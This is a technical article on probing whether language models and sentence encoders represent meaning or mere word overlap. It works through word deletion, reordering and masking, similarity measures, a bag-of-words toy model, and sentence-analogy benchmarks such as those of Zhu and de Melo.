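# Testing whether language models track meaning or wording by deleting, reordering and masking words

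## Sentences, altered versions and the question being tested

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict words. One way to test whether it represents what a sentence means, or mainly which words the sentence contains, is to delete, reorder or mask some of the words. A researcher gives the model both the original sentence and the *altered version*, then checks whether the model treats the two as equivalent.

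"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a system that registers only which words are present cannot tell them apart, while a system that registers who bit whom can. However, randomly deleting, reordering or masking words does not always change a sentence's meaning, so a model should sometimes treat the original and altered versions alike.

### Three ways to alter a sentence

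*Sentence Analogies* (Zhu and de Melo, 2020) uses the sentence "A man is singing a song and playing the guitar". It has ten words, so altering 20% of them, a common share in these tests, means altering two.

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| None | A man is singing a song and playing the guitar. |
| Random deletion | A man is a song and playing the. |
| Random masking | A man is [MASK] a song and playing the [MASK]. |
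| Random reordering | A guitar is singing a song and playing the man. |

In this example, deletion and masking both affect the words "singing" and "guitar". Masking replaces each with a placeholder, so the other eight words keep their positions and the gaps stay visible. Reordering keeps all ten words but swaps "man" and "guitar". Each version is one random draw, and another draw can do much less damage. Deleting "a song", for instance, leaves "A man is singing and playing the guitar", which is grammatical and true whenever the original is.

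*ANALOGICAL* (Wijesiriwardene, Wickramarachchi and colleagues, 2023) alters a fixed 20% of the words, while Zhu and de Melo delete words with a probability of 20%. If each word is drawn independently, a ten-word sentence loses two words on average but has about an 11% chance (0.8 to the tenth power) of losing none. To reorder a sentence, Zhu and de Melo pick one word as a pivot and swap everything before it with everything after it. With "and" as the pivot, the guitar sentence becomes "playing the guitar and a man is singing a song". All ten words change position, but the phrases on either side of "and" stay intact, so the share of words moved is a poor measure of how much a reordering damages a sentence.

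### From tokens to one vector per sentence

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, each a word or piece of a word from a fixed list. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a list of 30,000 tokens. Each token then gets a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding, which has 768 numbers in the smaller BERT model. This starting vector is the sum of three parts: one for the token's identity, one for its position, and one for which of two input sentences it belongs to. When two words in a sentence trade places, only the position part of each word's starting vector changes.

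Each layer of the network then updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens, a step called attention. The smaller BERT has twelve layers. The vectors each layer outputs are called hidden states. By the last layer, the vector for "guitar" depends on the words around it, so it will generally differ between "playing the guitar" and "a guitar is singing".

Comparing sentences requires one vector per sentence, and the rule that produces it is called *pooling*. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) tried three rules: take the vector of the special classification token that BERT puts before every input, average all the token vectors, or take the largest value in each dimension. Models that read strictly from left to right need a different rule, because only the last token has access to the whole sentence. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*,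 Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore used the vector of the closing full stop. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds an end-of-sequence token and uses its final vector.

"Averaging" covers two different methods. The older one averages fixed word vectors, such as those from GloVe, in which a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. This makes it a bag-of-words encoder, which ignores word order, so "A guitar is singing a song and playing the man" gets exactly the same vector as the original sentence. Zhu and de Melo note that this method still does surprisingly well in many applications. The other method averages BERT's output vectors, which word order has already affected.

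Reimers and Gurevych compared vector similarity with human similarity ratings on seven datasets and found that averaged GloVe vectors matched the ratings better than BERT's vectors did. On a rank correlation multiplied by 100, averaged GloVe vectors scored 61, averaged BERT outputs 55, and BERT's classification token 29. Devlin and colleagues had warned that the classification token's vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without further training, because BERT's original training used it only to predict whether one passage followed another. If a test relies on this vector and altered versions of a sentence land in unexpected places, the cause may be the vector rather than what the network as a whole represents.

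### Measuring closeness

Two measures do most of the work. *Cosine similarity* depends only on the angle between two vectors: it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *Euclidean distance* is the straight-line distance between their end points. In two dimensions:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u_1v_1+u_2v_2}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert} \qquad d(u,v)=\sqrt{(u_1-v_1)^2+(u_2-v_2)^2}$$

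Suppose an original sentence has the vector (3, 4) and two altered versions have the vectors (6, 8) and (4, 3). The vector (6, 8) points the same way as the original but is twice as long, so its cosine with the original is 1 and its distance is 5. For (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and the distance is about 1.4. So (6, 8) is closer to the original by cosine, but (4, 3) is closer by distance.

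Many recent systems avoid the conflict by scaling every vector to length one. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes this step for its models, and *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses it in its evaluations. The squared distance between vectors u and v then equals 2 − 2cos(u,v), so distance and cosine similarity rank pairs identically.

A few dimensions with very large values can dominate the cosine. Denning and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling each dimension using its average and spread over a large set of sentences. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues prefer the Mahalanobis distance, a version of the Euclidean distance that allows for correlations between dimensions. With any measure, a single value means little on its own. For example, a cosine of 0.95 is high only if unrelated sentences score well below that in the same model.

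### Three kinds of training, and who meets the mask

BERT is a *masked language model*. Devlin and colleagues chose 15% of the tokens in each training text at random and trained the network to recover them from the words on both sides. Of the chosen tokens, 80% became [MASK], 10% became a random token and 10% stayed as they were. This mixture reduces the mismatch between training and the tasks the model is later adapted for, where [MASK] does not occur. About 12% of the tokens in BERT's training input were therefore [MASK]. A sentence with 20% of its tokens masked is somewhat more damaged than that, but it is still the kind of input BERT was trained to complete.

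A *decoder model*, the type behind GPT and most chatbots, learns to predict the next token. Its attention is causal, meaning that a token's vector can draw only on that token and earlier ones. Ordinary decoder training doesn't use [MASK]. Decoders such as Llama 2 and Mistral have no mask token, so BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024) used an underscore instead in *LLM2Vec*. A [MASK] typed into a decoder's prompt is therefore ordinary text, and the model's handling of it presumably depends on training documents that mention masks. Masked diffusion models also generate text, but they do learn to fill in masked tokens. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one, LLaDA, whose training masks anything from none to all of the tokens. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) extends the approach to 100 billion parameters.

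A *dedicated embedding model* usually starts out as one of these and gets further training to place sentences well in vector space. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes contrastive training as the dominant recipe: pull the vectors of paired texts together and push dissimilar ones apart. In one variant from Reimers and Gurevych, each training example has an anchor sentence *a*, a positive *p* that should be near it and a negative *n* that should not, and training minimises

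$$\max(\lVert a-p\rVert-\lVert a-n\rVert+1,\;0)$$

This quantity is zero when the positive is closer to the anchor than the negative is by at least 1. Another variant, trained on about a million sentence pairs labeled as entailment, contradiction or neither, scored 75, compared with 55 for averaged BERT outputs.

Contrastive training does not need a mask, so whether an embedding model has seen one depends on its earlier training. Models built from BERT have seen one, while the Qwen3 embedding models were built from a decoder trained without one. For LLM2Vec, BehnamGhader and colleagues start with a decoder but add a round of masked prediction, using the underscore as the mask, before the contrastive stage. I think most practitioners would agree that the choice of training pairs matters more than the mask.

 

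LLM2Vec forms a positive pair by passing one sentence through the network twice, with different units randomly switched off each time. Both members of the pair therefore have the same words in the same order, while the negatives are other sentences. A network could largely meet this objective by matching words.

Older tests mostly used encoders like BERT and newer ones often use decoders, so differences in their results can come from training data as well as architecture. Okada and colleagues trained matched pairs of encoders and decoders on the same data. With half a billion parameters, in English, the encoder averaged 53.7 on a set of embedding tasks and the decoder 52.1. A decoder of the same size with 10 trillion tokens of earlier training reached 56.5. Much of the decoders' advantage therefore comes from the volume and content of their training data.

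### Wording and meaning

*Surface form* is a sentence's exact words in order. *Lexical overlap* is the share of words two sentences have in common, regardless of order. *Meaning*, in the narrow sense used in these tests, is who did what to whom and what the sentence affirms or denies.

Sentences can mean the same thing with few words in common, or differ in meaning with most words in common. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues give an example of each. "I can speak two languages" and "I am bilingual" share only the word "I" but mean the same, while "I like chocolate" and "I do not like chocolate" differ by two words and contradict each other. Denning and colleagues make a similar comparison using roles, meaning who did what to whom. "The author was saved by the lawyer" keeps the meaning of "The lawyer saved the author", but "The author saved the lawyer" reverses it using the same words. They chose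 roles because working them out is closely tied to language, whereas common sense and logical inference are abilities separate from language in humans.

Their sentences are also reversible, meaning that either person could plausibly have saved the other. The guitar sentence is not reversible, so anyone who saw its ten words in random order could guess who was playing what. A model that handles a scrambled version of it may therefore be relying on plausibility alone.

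### What "equivalent" can mean in a test

The loosest criterion treats two sentences as equivalent if their embeddings are close. The researcher reports the cosine or distance between the embeddings, often averaged over thousands of pairs. Closeness is a matter of degree, so someone has to decide how close the embeddings must be for the sentences to count as equivalent.

In a stricter design, Zhu and de Melo give the model one correct sentence and several altered versions of it, and count how often the correct one scores highest. If the correct sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the target and the closest altered version has 0.95, the model passes, even though the altered version might well have counted as equivalent too in a closeness test.

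The third criterion is behavioural. The model performs a task, such as deciding whether one statement follows from another, and the test is whether its answer stays the same after the alteration. One can also ask a model about the pair directly. Zhang and colleagues train a companion model that reads two texts together and scores their relevance from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. Denning and colleagues avoid prompts for their purpose, on the grounds that a model must then understand the question as well as the sentences. An unchanged answer need not mean that the model missed the change, since a glowing film review is still positive after losing two words.

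A model is *invariant* to a change if its output stays the same, and *sensitive* to it if its output differs. It should be invariant to a rewording, which keeps the meaning, and sensitive to a role swap, which changes it. A random edit can either keep or change the meaning.

### Three senses of "analogy"

Some of this literature calls two texts with the same meaning an *analogical pair*, which sits awkwardly beside two older uses of the word.

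A proportion has the form "A is to B as C is to D", as in "Paris is to France as Berlin is to Germany". Arithmetic on word vectors can often find the fourth term from the other three. Subtracting the vector for Paris from the vector for France and adding the vector for Berlin gives a vector whose nearest word should be Germany. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) applies the same procedure to sentence embeddings and hidden states.

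Cognitive scientists usually use "analogy" more broadly, to mean a mapping of structure from one situation to another. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, trace the best-known account to Dedre Gentner's 1983 work. For example, a planet orbits the sun as an electron orbits a nucleus, although planets and electrons have little else in common. Gentner separates the attributes of things from the relations between them. Two situations are literally similar if both match, similar only in appearance if just the attributes match, and analogous if just the relations match. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of electric current as water in a pipe. Whole stories can also be analogous. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, pair missing a train but meeting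 a dear friend with getting injured but coming back stronger, and they test models against a distractor story with wording similar to the source.

The looser use needs only two texts, X and Y, that a benchmark labels as alike in meaning. A sentence and its altered copy can be an analogy only in this last sense. They form one pair, and a proportion needs two. They also mention the same man and the same guitar, or most of the same things, so in Gentner's scheme they are literally similar if the alteration preserves the relations between those things, and a case of mere appearance if it doesn't. The solver of a classical analogy has to see a shared structure behind different words, whereas an altered sentence already shares most of its words with the original but may not share its structure.

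## What each alteration does to meaning and to word overlap

Whether an edit damages a sentence depends mostly on which words it hits. Take "The cook is serving delicious soup to a hungry guest", which has ten words, all different. Delete "delicious" and the result is weaker, but true whenever the original is. Delete "is serving" and only a fragment remains. Delete "serving" and "soup" and the result is the grammatical but alarming "The cook is delicious to a hungry guest". There are 45 ways to delete two words from this sentence, and dropping "delicious" and "hungry" is almost the only one that leaves good English that still follows from the original. (Dropping "the" and "a" gives a headline, which most readers would understand perfectly well.)

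*An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning) describes how a single deletion affects truth. By default the original entails the shortened version, since every red car is a car. Deleting "not" turns a statement into its negation. The default also fails for some adjectives. A former student is not a student, and an alleged spy may or may not be a spy. Deleting an adjective from a negated sentence can give a stronger claim, which could be false. If the cook is *not* serving delicious soup, it doesn't follow that the cook is not serving soup. Context can also make an adjective redundant. *Most babies are little and most problems are huge* (Pavlick and Callison-Burch, 2016) gives the example of a "deadly" attack that killed at least 12 civilians, where removing "deadly" loses no information.

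A 20% deletion in a 25-word sentence removes five words, and the effects compound. MacCartney and Manning join the relations produced by successive edits to work out how the first sentence relates to the last. When they drew the relations at random, it took an average of only five joins before nothing could be concluded. Real deletions are less erratic, because if each one only weakens the statement, the original still entails the result. But deleting a single "not" or "alleged" is enough to break that entailment.

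Reordering a sentence's words can preserve its meaning, change it or destroy it. "To a hungry guest the cook is serving delicious soup" is stilted but means the same as the original. "The guest is serving delicious soup to a hungry cook" swaps the roles, and "The hungry cook is serving delicious soup to a guest" moves one adjective and changes who is hungry. Most of the other 3.6 million orders are nonsense. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) found that the words of an English sentence can rarely be rearranged into another sentence with substantially different information.

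How often reordering changes meaning depends on how the words are reordered. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) compared pairs of sentences made of exactly the same words. Among roughly 1,000 such pairs that occurred naturally in a collection of Quora questions, only 20% differed in meaning. The researchers then made new pairs from Quora and Wikipedia sentences by swapping words of the same grammatical type, kept only the fluent results, and asked five people to judge each pair. Of these new pairs, 67% from Quora and 88% from Wikipedia differed in meaning. The procedure accounts for some of that gap, because the researchers had removed nearly all the harmless swaps of "A and B" to "B and A". The judges also disagreed on some pairs. Three of the five said that "why is 20th-century music so different from 21st-century music" changes meaning when the centuries are exchanged.

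Masking leaves a gap without making a new claim, and the remaining words may or may not determine what belongs there. In "delicious soup [MASK] a hungry guest", the missing word is almost certainly "to". In "serving [MASK] soup", it could be "hot", "cold" or "vegetable". In "The cook is [MASK] serving soup", it could be "still" or "not", so the reader can't tell whether the cook is serving soup. *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021) uses prompts such as "a balloon is [MASK]", where the context permits many answers. A model can fill such a gap with a plausible word without recovering the original sentence.

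### Why a random edit has no fixed label

Knowing that 20% of the words were deleted is therefore not enough to determine whether the correct answer is "equivalent" or "different". Researchers have nevertheless assigned a single answer to whole classes of random edits, some choosing "equivalent" and others "different".

The assumption that such edits are harmless comes largely from data augmentation, the practice of enlarging a training set with altered copies of its examples. In *EDA*, Wei and Zou (2019) randomly deleted or swapped words in labeled sentences and kept the labels. Deletion turned "A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life" into "A sad, superior human out on the roads of life." A label such as "positive review" may well still apply, but the sentence is now about a person instead of a comedy.

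Wei and Zou checked whether labels survived alteration. They trained a network on unaltered texts labeled as pros or cons, ran originals and altered versions through it, and plotted its vectors in two dimensions. The altered versions landed close to their originals, which Wei and Zou took as a sign that most labels still held. But a network that registered little beyond which words were present would produce the same picture, so it would be circular to use this check when testing whether a model tracks meaning.

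A gain in accuracy doesn't show that an alteration preserves meaning. *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (2023) defines "safety" as the probability that an alteration leaves the label correct, and notes that random swaps and deletions, which don't guarantee this, improved models more than synonym replacement, which is safer. *NL-Augmenter* (2021), a collection of text alterations, warns that random deletion is destructive and likely to change meaning. A single swap can also change meaning. *Easy Data Augmentation in Sentiment Analysis of Cyberbullying* (2023) quotes an Indonesian comment mocking someone's failed plastic surgery. Swapping the words for "honest" and "plastic surgery" made it imply that the surgery had gone well.

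In contrastive training, the label on an altered sentence determines whether the model learns to treat it as equivalent to the original. *CLEAR* (2020) treats two altered versions of one sentence, made by deletion or reordering among other edits, as a positive pair, and *ConSERT* (2021) does the same with shuffled tokens. In contrast, *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) uses captions with rearranged words as negatives, to make CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, sensitive to word order. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) describes the method as shuffling or swapping content words, such as nouns and adjectives, and then training the model to prefer the true caption. This works for "The horse is eating the grass", because swapping the nouns makes the caption false. However, *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient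 Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that many swapped captions still describe the picture, in which case the model learns to reject a correct caption. Two benchmarks of sentence analogies also disagree about whether to treat deletions and reorderings as equivalent to the original sentence.

In *SimCSE*, Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) trained BERT to place each sentence close to a copy of itself, then compared its similarity scores with human ratings. The rank correlation, times 100, was 82.5 with unedited copies, 75.9 with one word deleted from the copy and 72.2 with 20% deleted. It fell to 62.2 when BERT itself replaced 15% of the words, which fits the point about plausible fillers. But replacing a single word with a synonym, which should usually keep the meaning, also lowered the score, to 77.4, so training on pairs wrongly treated as having the same meaning can't fully explain the drop.

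It is sounder to choose edits for their effect on meaning. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail et al., 2025) converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes the graph by a rule, and generates a new sentence from it. The rules negate something, swap roles, remove an element, or replace a word with its antonym or a more general term. A rule does not guarantee a particular effect on meaning. The removed element may be a negation, for example, and replacing "penguins" with "birds" in "penguins can't fly" turns a true statement false. The researchers therefore kept only sentences that a separate model classified, with over 90% confidence, as contradicting the original. Two human annotators each checked 200 of these and agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them. Removals made up less than a tenth of the remaining examples, perhaps because most removals weaken a statement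 without contradicting it.

### What a bag-of-words encoder would score

Before running any model, one can calculate what an encoder with no access to word order would do. Give each of the cook sentence's ten words a vector of length 1, at right angles to the vectors of all other words, and add them up to get the sentence vector *s*. Averaging would shorten the vector but leave its direction, and so every cosine, unchanged. The dot product of a word vector with itself is 1 and with any other is 0, so

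$$s=e_1+e_2+\dots+e_{10},\qquad s\cdot s=10,\qquad \lVert s\rVert=\sqrt{10}$$

Let *t* be the vector of a second sentence, also without repeated words. The dot product of *s* and *t* is then just the number of words the two sentences share, and the length of *t* is the square root of its number of words. This gives

$$\cos(s,t)=\frac{\text{shared words}}{\sqrt{10\times\text{words in the second sentence}}}$$

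Reordering a ten-word sentence keeps all ten words, so the cosine between the two versions is 10/10, or 1. Inserting "not" also keeps the ten shared words but makes the second sentence eleven words long. Replacing a word with its antonym reduces the shared words to nine. Deleting two words leaves an eight-word sentence with eight shared words.

Both masks have the same vector *m*, so the altered sentence is the sum of eight word vectors and 2*m*. Its squared length is 8 + 2² = 12. With two different words in place of the masks, it would be 8 + 1 + 1 = 10.

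| Alteration | Result | Cosine with the original | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless reordering | To a hungry guest the cook is serving delicious soup | 10/√(10 × 10) = 1 | Same |
| Role swap | The guest is serving delicious soup to a hungry cook | 10/√(10 × 10) = 1 | Different event |
| "Not" inserted | The cook is not serving delicious soup to a hungry guest | 10/√(10 × 11) = 0.953 | Contradiction |
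| One antonym | The cook is serving disgusting soup to a hungry guest | 9/√(10 × 10) = 0.9 | Contradiction |
| Two adjectives deleted | The cook is serving soup to a guest | 8/√(10 × 8) = 0.894 | Weaker, still true |
| Two other words deleted | The cook is delicious to a hungry guest | 8/√(10 × 8) = 0.894 | Different claim |
| Two words masked | The cook is serving [MASK] soup to a [MASK] guest | 8/√(10 × 12) = 0.730 | Partly open |
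| Paraphrase, four words replaced | The chef is giving tasty soup to a hungry diner | 6/√(10 × 10) = 0.6 | Same, or nearly |

By similarity in meaning, the paraphrase and the harmless reordering should rank highest, followed by the deletion of two adjectives, with the contradictions and the role swap well below. The bag-of-words encoder ranks the paraphrase last, below a contradiction, the role swap and a sentence in which the cook is edible.

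Masking scores low mainly because every mask adds the same vector, not because the meaning changes. If the encoder skipped masks, the cosine would be 0.894, the same as for deletion. The masking score also depends on sentence length. Masking four words out of twenty, still 20%, gives 16/√(20 × 32), or 0.632, whereas deleting 20% gives 0.894 at any length. A finding that a model is "more robust to deletion than to masking" could therefore result from how the cosine is calculated.

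Real paraphrases can have a bag-of-words similarity above or below 0.6. Li and colleagues measured an average of 0.9 for the paraphrases in PAWS and 0.4 for a set written by ChatGPT. An encoder that only counts words would appear to do very well on the PAWS paraphrases and poorly on the ChatGPT set.

Human ratings do not give a single ranking by meaning either. *SemEval-2014 Task 1* (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014) used the SICK dataset of about 10,000 sentence pairs for a competition. People rated how related the sentences in each pair were on a five-point scale. They gave 2.9 to a pair with one sentence about children making snow angels and another about angels making snow on children. Yet 653 of the 712 contradictory pairs in the training half scored 3 or more, since contradictory sentences are usually about the same subject. Word overlap alone correlated with these ratings at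 0.63. When used to decide whether one sentence entailed the other, contradicted it or did neither, overlap was right 56.2% of the time, slightly less often than always answering "neither". So a good match with similarity ratings is weak evidence that an encoder can detect a reversal.

### Where real encoders depart from the toy model

The calculation assumes that words are unrelated, equally important, never repeated and unaffected by their neighbors. All four assumptions are false for real encoders, though some matter more than others.

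Related words usually have similar vectors. Suppose each replacement in the paraphrase has a cosine of *c* with the word it replaces and 0 with every other word. The paraphrase then scores (6 + 4*c*)/10, or 0.88 when *c* = 0.7. Antonyms often have similar vectors too, because they tend to occur in the same contexts. With the same *c*, the sentence with "disgusting" scores (9 + *c*)/10, or 0.97. Even if the antonym's cosine were 0, the paraphrase would need synonyms with cosines above 0.75 to score higher. It could never score higher than the role swap, which stays at 1.

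Repeated words distort the weights. In the previous section's "A man is singing a song and playing the guitar", the word "a" occurs twice, so it contributes 2² = 4 to a squared length of 12. Deleting "singing" and "guitar" leaves a cosine of √(10/12), or 0.913. Deleting both copies of "a" lowers the cosine further, to √(8/12), or 0.816, although the reader loses very little meaning. Many practical systems give common words less weight for this reason.

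Real embeddings also tend to cluster in what Gao and colleagues describe as a narrow cone. If any two different words in the toy model had a cosine of 0.5, two ten-word sentences with no words in common would score 0.909. The paraphrase would rise to 0.964 and the antonym to 0.991. The ranking stays the same, but all scores from unrelated to identical now fall between 0.91 and 1.

The effect of reordering depends most on whether a model's word vectors change with context. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) notes that shuffling a text leaves a collection of fixed word vectors unchanged. Shuffling does change the vectors of BERT or GPT, so their cosine for a reordered sentence can fall below 1. But a lower cosine shows only that order affects the vector. The harmless reordering of the cook sentence moves nearly every word, while the role swap moves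 only two, so an encoder that registered positions but not roles could easily place the role swap closer to the original than the harmless reordering.

### Ignoring a change and overreacting to one

A model can go wrong by missing a change that matters or by reacting to one that doesn't. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, define both errors for a classifier. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's answer to an input, *O*(*x*) for the correct answer, and *x′* for an altered version of an input that the model got right. The altered version is

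$$\text{fickle if } f(x')\neq f(x)\text{ and }O(x')=O(x)$$

$$\text{obstinate if } f(x')=f(x)\text{ and }O(x')\neq O(x)$$

In one example, BERT correctly marked two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates. Changing "digital" to "digitized" in one question caused a fickle error, in which BERT called them different. Changing "difference" to "sameness" caused an obstinate error, in which BERT was still 97.6% confident that they were duplicates.

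*O* is the correct answer to a particular task, so a change of meaning may not change *O*, as with the film review that stays positive. "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" supports the conclusion that we should do something outdoors, and it still does if we replace "great" with "bad".

Training a model to avoid one kind of error can make the other more common. Chen and colleagues trained BERT to withstand synonym replacement on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The success rate of synonym attacks, which look for fickle errors, fell from 36% to 11%, but that of antonym attacks, which look for obstinate errors, rose from 56% to 63%. Adding antonym versions as negatives during training lowered the antonym figure to about 35%, with synonym attacks succeeding about 26% of the time. The researchers argue that if a synonym version lies farther from the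 original than an antonym version does, a model taught to ignore everything within the larger distance will ignore the antonym as well. In the toy model, the paraphrase also lies farther from the original than the antonym does.

A test that measures only one of these errors can therefore give a bad model a good score. An encoder that gave every sentence the same vector would be perfectly invariant to deletion, reordering and masking. More realistically, suppose a model gives "The cook is serving soup to a guest" a cosine of 0.9 with the original. An encoder that counts shared words would produce about that score, and so might one that represents the scene, since the cook is still serving the soup. The score is hardly evidence for one over the other. Even invariance to a role swap has more than one explanation, since the network may never have represented the roles, or pooling may have lost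 them.

One way to separate the accounts is to hold word overlap fixed and vary meaning, because they then predict different results. Deleting either "cheerful" or "not" from "The cheerful cook is not serving soup to a guest" leaves nine of the original's ten words, and the bag-of-words encoder scores both versions at √0.9, or 0.949. If a model consistently places the version without "cheerful" closer to the original, its scores must depend on more than the number of shared words. The model could still simply be giving "not" a heavy weight, which a researcher can check with sentences where removing "not" changes the meaning less.

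The more demanding test compares the original with both its paraphrase, which shares six of its words, and its role swap, which shares all ten. The role swap is closer by word count, but the paraphrase preserves who served whom. Tests built on near-copies use this design. If the paraphrase's vector is closer to the original's across many different sentences, then meaning outweighs wording in that model's vectors, at least for the kind of change tested. If the role swap's vector is closer, the vectors may still contain the roles, but with too little weight to offset the four changed words in the paraphrase. Comparing the role swap with the harmless reordering would help here, because both contain all ten words but only the reordering keeps the original meaning.

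## Sentence-analogy benchmarks that label the same alterations in opposite ways

In 2020, Zhu and de Melo built a test in which a sentence with some of its words deleted, masked or reordered is always a wrong answer. In 2023, Wijesiriwardene and colleagues built one in which a sentence altered in the same three ways counts as equivalent to the original, so a good model should place the two close together. A model could do well on both tests, but a model that achieved the later test's ideal result, a distance of zero between the original and altered sentences, could not pass the earlier test.

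### Altered copies as wrong answers

Zhu and de Melo use analogies of the classical form "A is to B as C is to D", with whole sentences in place of words. Given A, B and C, the task is to pick D from a set of candidates. The usual rule, 3CosAdd, uses the same arithmetic that leads from Paris, France and Berlin to Germany, and picks the candidate with the highest cosine:

$$D^{*}=\underset{D}{\arg\max}\;\cos(v_D,\;v_B-v_A+v_C),\qquad D\notin\{A,B,C\}$$

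If all vectors have length one, this ranks the candidates by cos(D,B) − cos(D,A) + cos(D,C). When A and B are similar sentences, the first two terms nearly cancel, and the rule picks whichever candidate is closest to C. Zhu and de Melo suspected that this often happens. When they allowed A, B and C as answers, accuracy on one group of analogies fell from 65% to 15% for BERT-base and from 82% to 41% for averaged GloVe vectors. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, call the standard test flawed even for single words, although they find that several popular word embeddings encode regular relations.

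That group of analogies was made by inserting word analogies into templates, such as "The man makes wooden crafts and arts" and the same sentence about a woman. Averaged GloVe vectors beat every version of BERT on it. This is expected because when two *n*-word sentences differ in one word, their averaged vectors differ by the difference between those two word vectors, divided by *n*. The sentence analogy therefore reduces to a word analogy, which GloVe handles well.

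Zhu and de Melo used altered copies in a different group of questions, where A and B are linked by a relation between whole sentences, such as entailment. A sentence entails many others, so they gave each of these questions a short list with one correct answer and several altered copies of it. In their published example, A is "The man is heaving barbells", B is "The man is lifting barbells" and C is "A man is singing a song and playing the guitar".

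| Candidate for D | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | A man is singing and playing the guitar. |
| "Not" inserted | A man is not singing and not playing the guitar. |
| Random deletion | A man is the guitar. |
| Random masking | A [MASK] is singing and playing the guitar. |
| Span deletion | A man is singing the guitar. |
| Reordering | And playing the guitar a man is singing. |

The correct answer in this example is C with "a song" deleted. A further deletion produces a wrong answer, which is reasonable because only that deletion destroys the meaning.

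Zhu and de Melo saw that random deletion would not always do that, since "John ate a yummy sandwich" still follows from "John ate a delicious sandwich" after "delicious" is deleted. So they never delete adjectives, adverbs, determiners or auxiliary verbs. In the guitar sentence, this protects "a", "is" and "the" and leaves five words that can be deleted. If each has a 20% chance of deletion, about a third of draws (0.8 to the fifth power) delete nothing and reproduce the correct answer. They force at least one deletion only in sentences of fewer than five words, and they don't mention redrawing longer sentences when nothing is deleted.

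Span deletion removes runs of words, three words long on average, which can include any kind of word. Zhu and de Melo checked by hand for span-deleted copies that kept their meaning, but they describe no such check for masking or reordering. In the example, the masked copy only hides who is playing, and the reordered copy is clumsy but means the same as the correct answer. They call reordered copies "likely grammatically incorrect and not an appropriate target". That standard concerns good English as much as meaning, and a model that tracked only meaning would be unlikely to reject the reordered copy in the example.

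With one copy of each kind, a list has six candidates, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Only the March 2020 preprint gives accuracies for entailment and negation, some of which are in the table below. 3CosMul, a variant of the rule, multiplies the similarities to B and C and divides by the similarity to A.

| Method | Entailment, 3CosAdd | Entailment, 3CosMul | Negation, 3CosAdd |
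|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Skip-Thought | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| BERT-large | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Discrete cosine transform | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| BERT-base | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Sentence-BERT models | 0.18 to 0.27 | 0.04 to 0.06 | 0.01 or less |
| Averaged GloVe | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

RoBERTa is a version of BERT trained on more data with a revised procedure. Skip-Thought is an older recurrent network trained to predict neighboring sentences.

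An accuracy of 1% is far below chance, so averaged GloVe vectors must systematically favor a wrong candidate. The reordered copy has the same averaged vector as the correct answer, so the correct answer can at best tie with it. Zhu and de Melo attribute the failure mainly to masking. Methods without a mask token treat the mask as an unknown word, and they usually chose the copy containing it.

The discrete cosine transform also starts from word vectors that don't change with context, but it summarizes how their values rise and fall along the sentence, so it keeps some information about word order. It has no attention and no further training, yet it scored 67% on entailment, well ahead of BERT-base. A high score on this test therefore requires sensitivity to damaged or disordered sentences, but not much else that one would call understanding.

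The choice of formula can also change the score a lot. Skip-Thought drops from 73% to 8% when 3CosMul replaces 3CosAdd on the same vectors, while RoBERTa-base scores 87% with either formula. If all the cosines are close to 1, multiplying and dividing them gives almost the same ranking as adding and subtracting them, so RoBERTa's stable score probably reflects how tightly its vectors cluster.

Sentence-BERT scored low even though it was trained on sentence pairs labeled for entailment and contradiction. It got the negation analogies almost always wrong. In one, C is "There is no boy hitting the football", the correct D is "A boy is hitting the football", and one wrong candidate is "A boy is not hitting the football". The wrong candidate means nearly the same as C. If 3CosAdd mostly picks the candidate closest to C, representing negation well will cause a model to fail this question. Zhu and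 de Melo suggest something similar when they write that these models may capture negation in ways "not amenable to analogical vector inference". This explanation doesn't account for the poor entailment scores, because in those questions the candidate with "not" contradicts C.

The entailment figures also need caution because they come from the preprint, and the published version of December 2020 reports conflicting results. In that version, Zhu and de Melo replaced both tables with charts, added three relations (including active to passive) and reported that most models except XLNet-Large and GloVe did relatively well on entailment, which is hard to reconcile with the preprint's 18% for Sentence-BERT. They also named GenSen, a recurrent encoder, as the best model overall under 3CosMul, although it had scored below 1% under 3CosMul on both relations in the preprint. In the preprint, training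 on entailment data left models prone to choosing the copy with "not". In the published version, the same training helped BERT-based models reject that copy but made them more likely to choose span deletions and reorderings. The data or the candidate lists must have changed between the two versions, so the 87% comes from an early version of the test.

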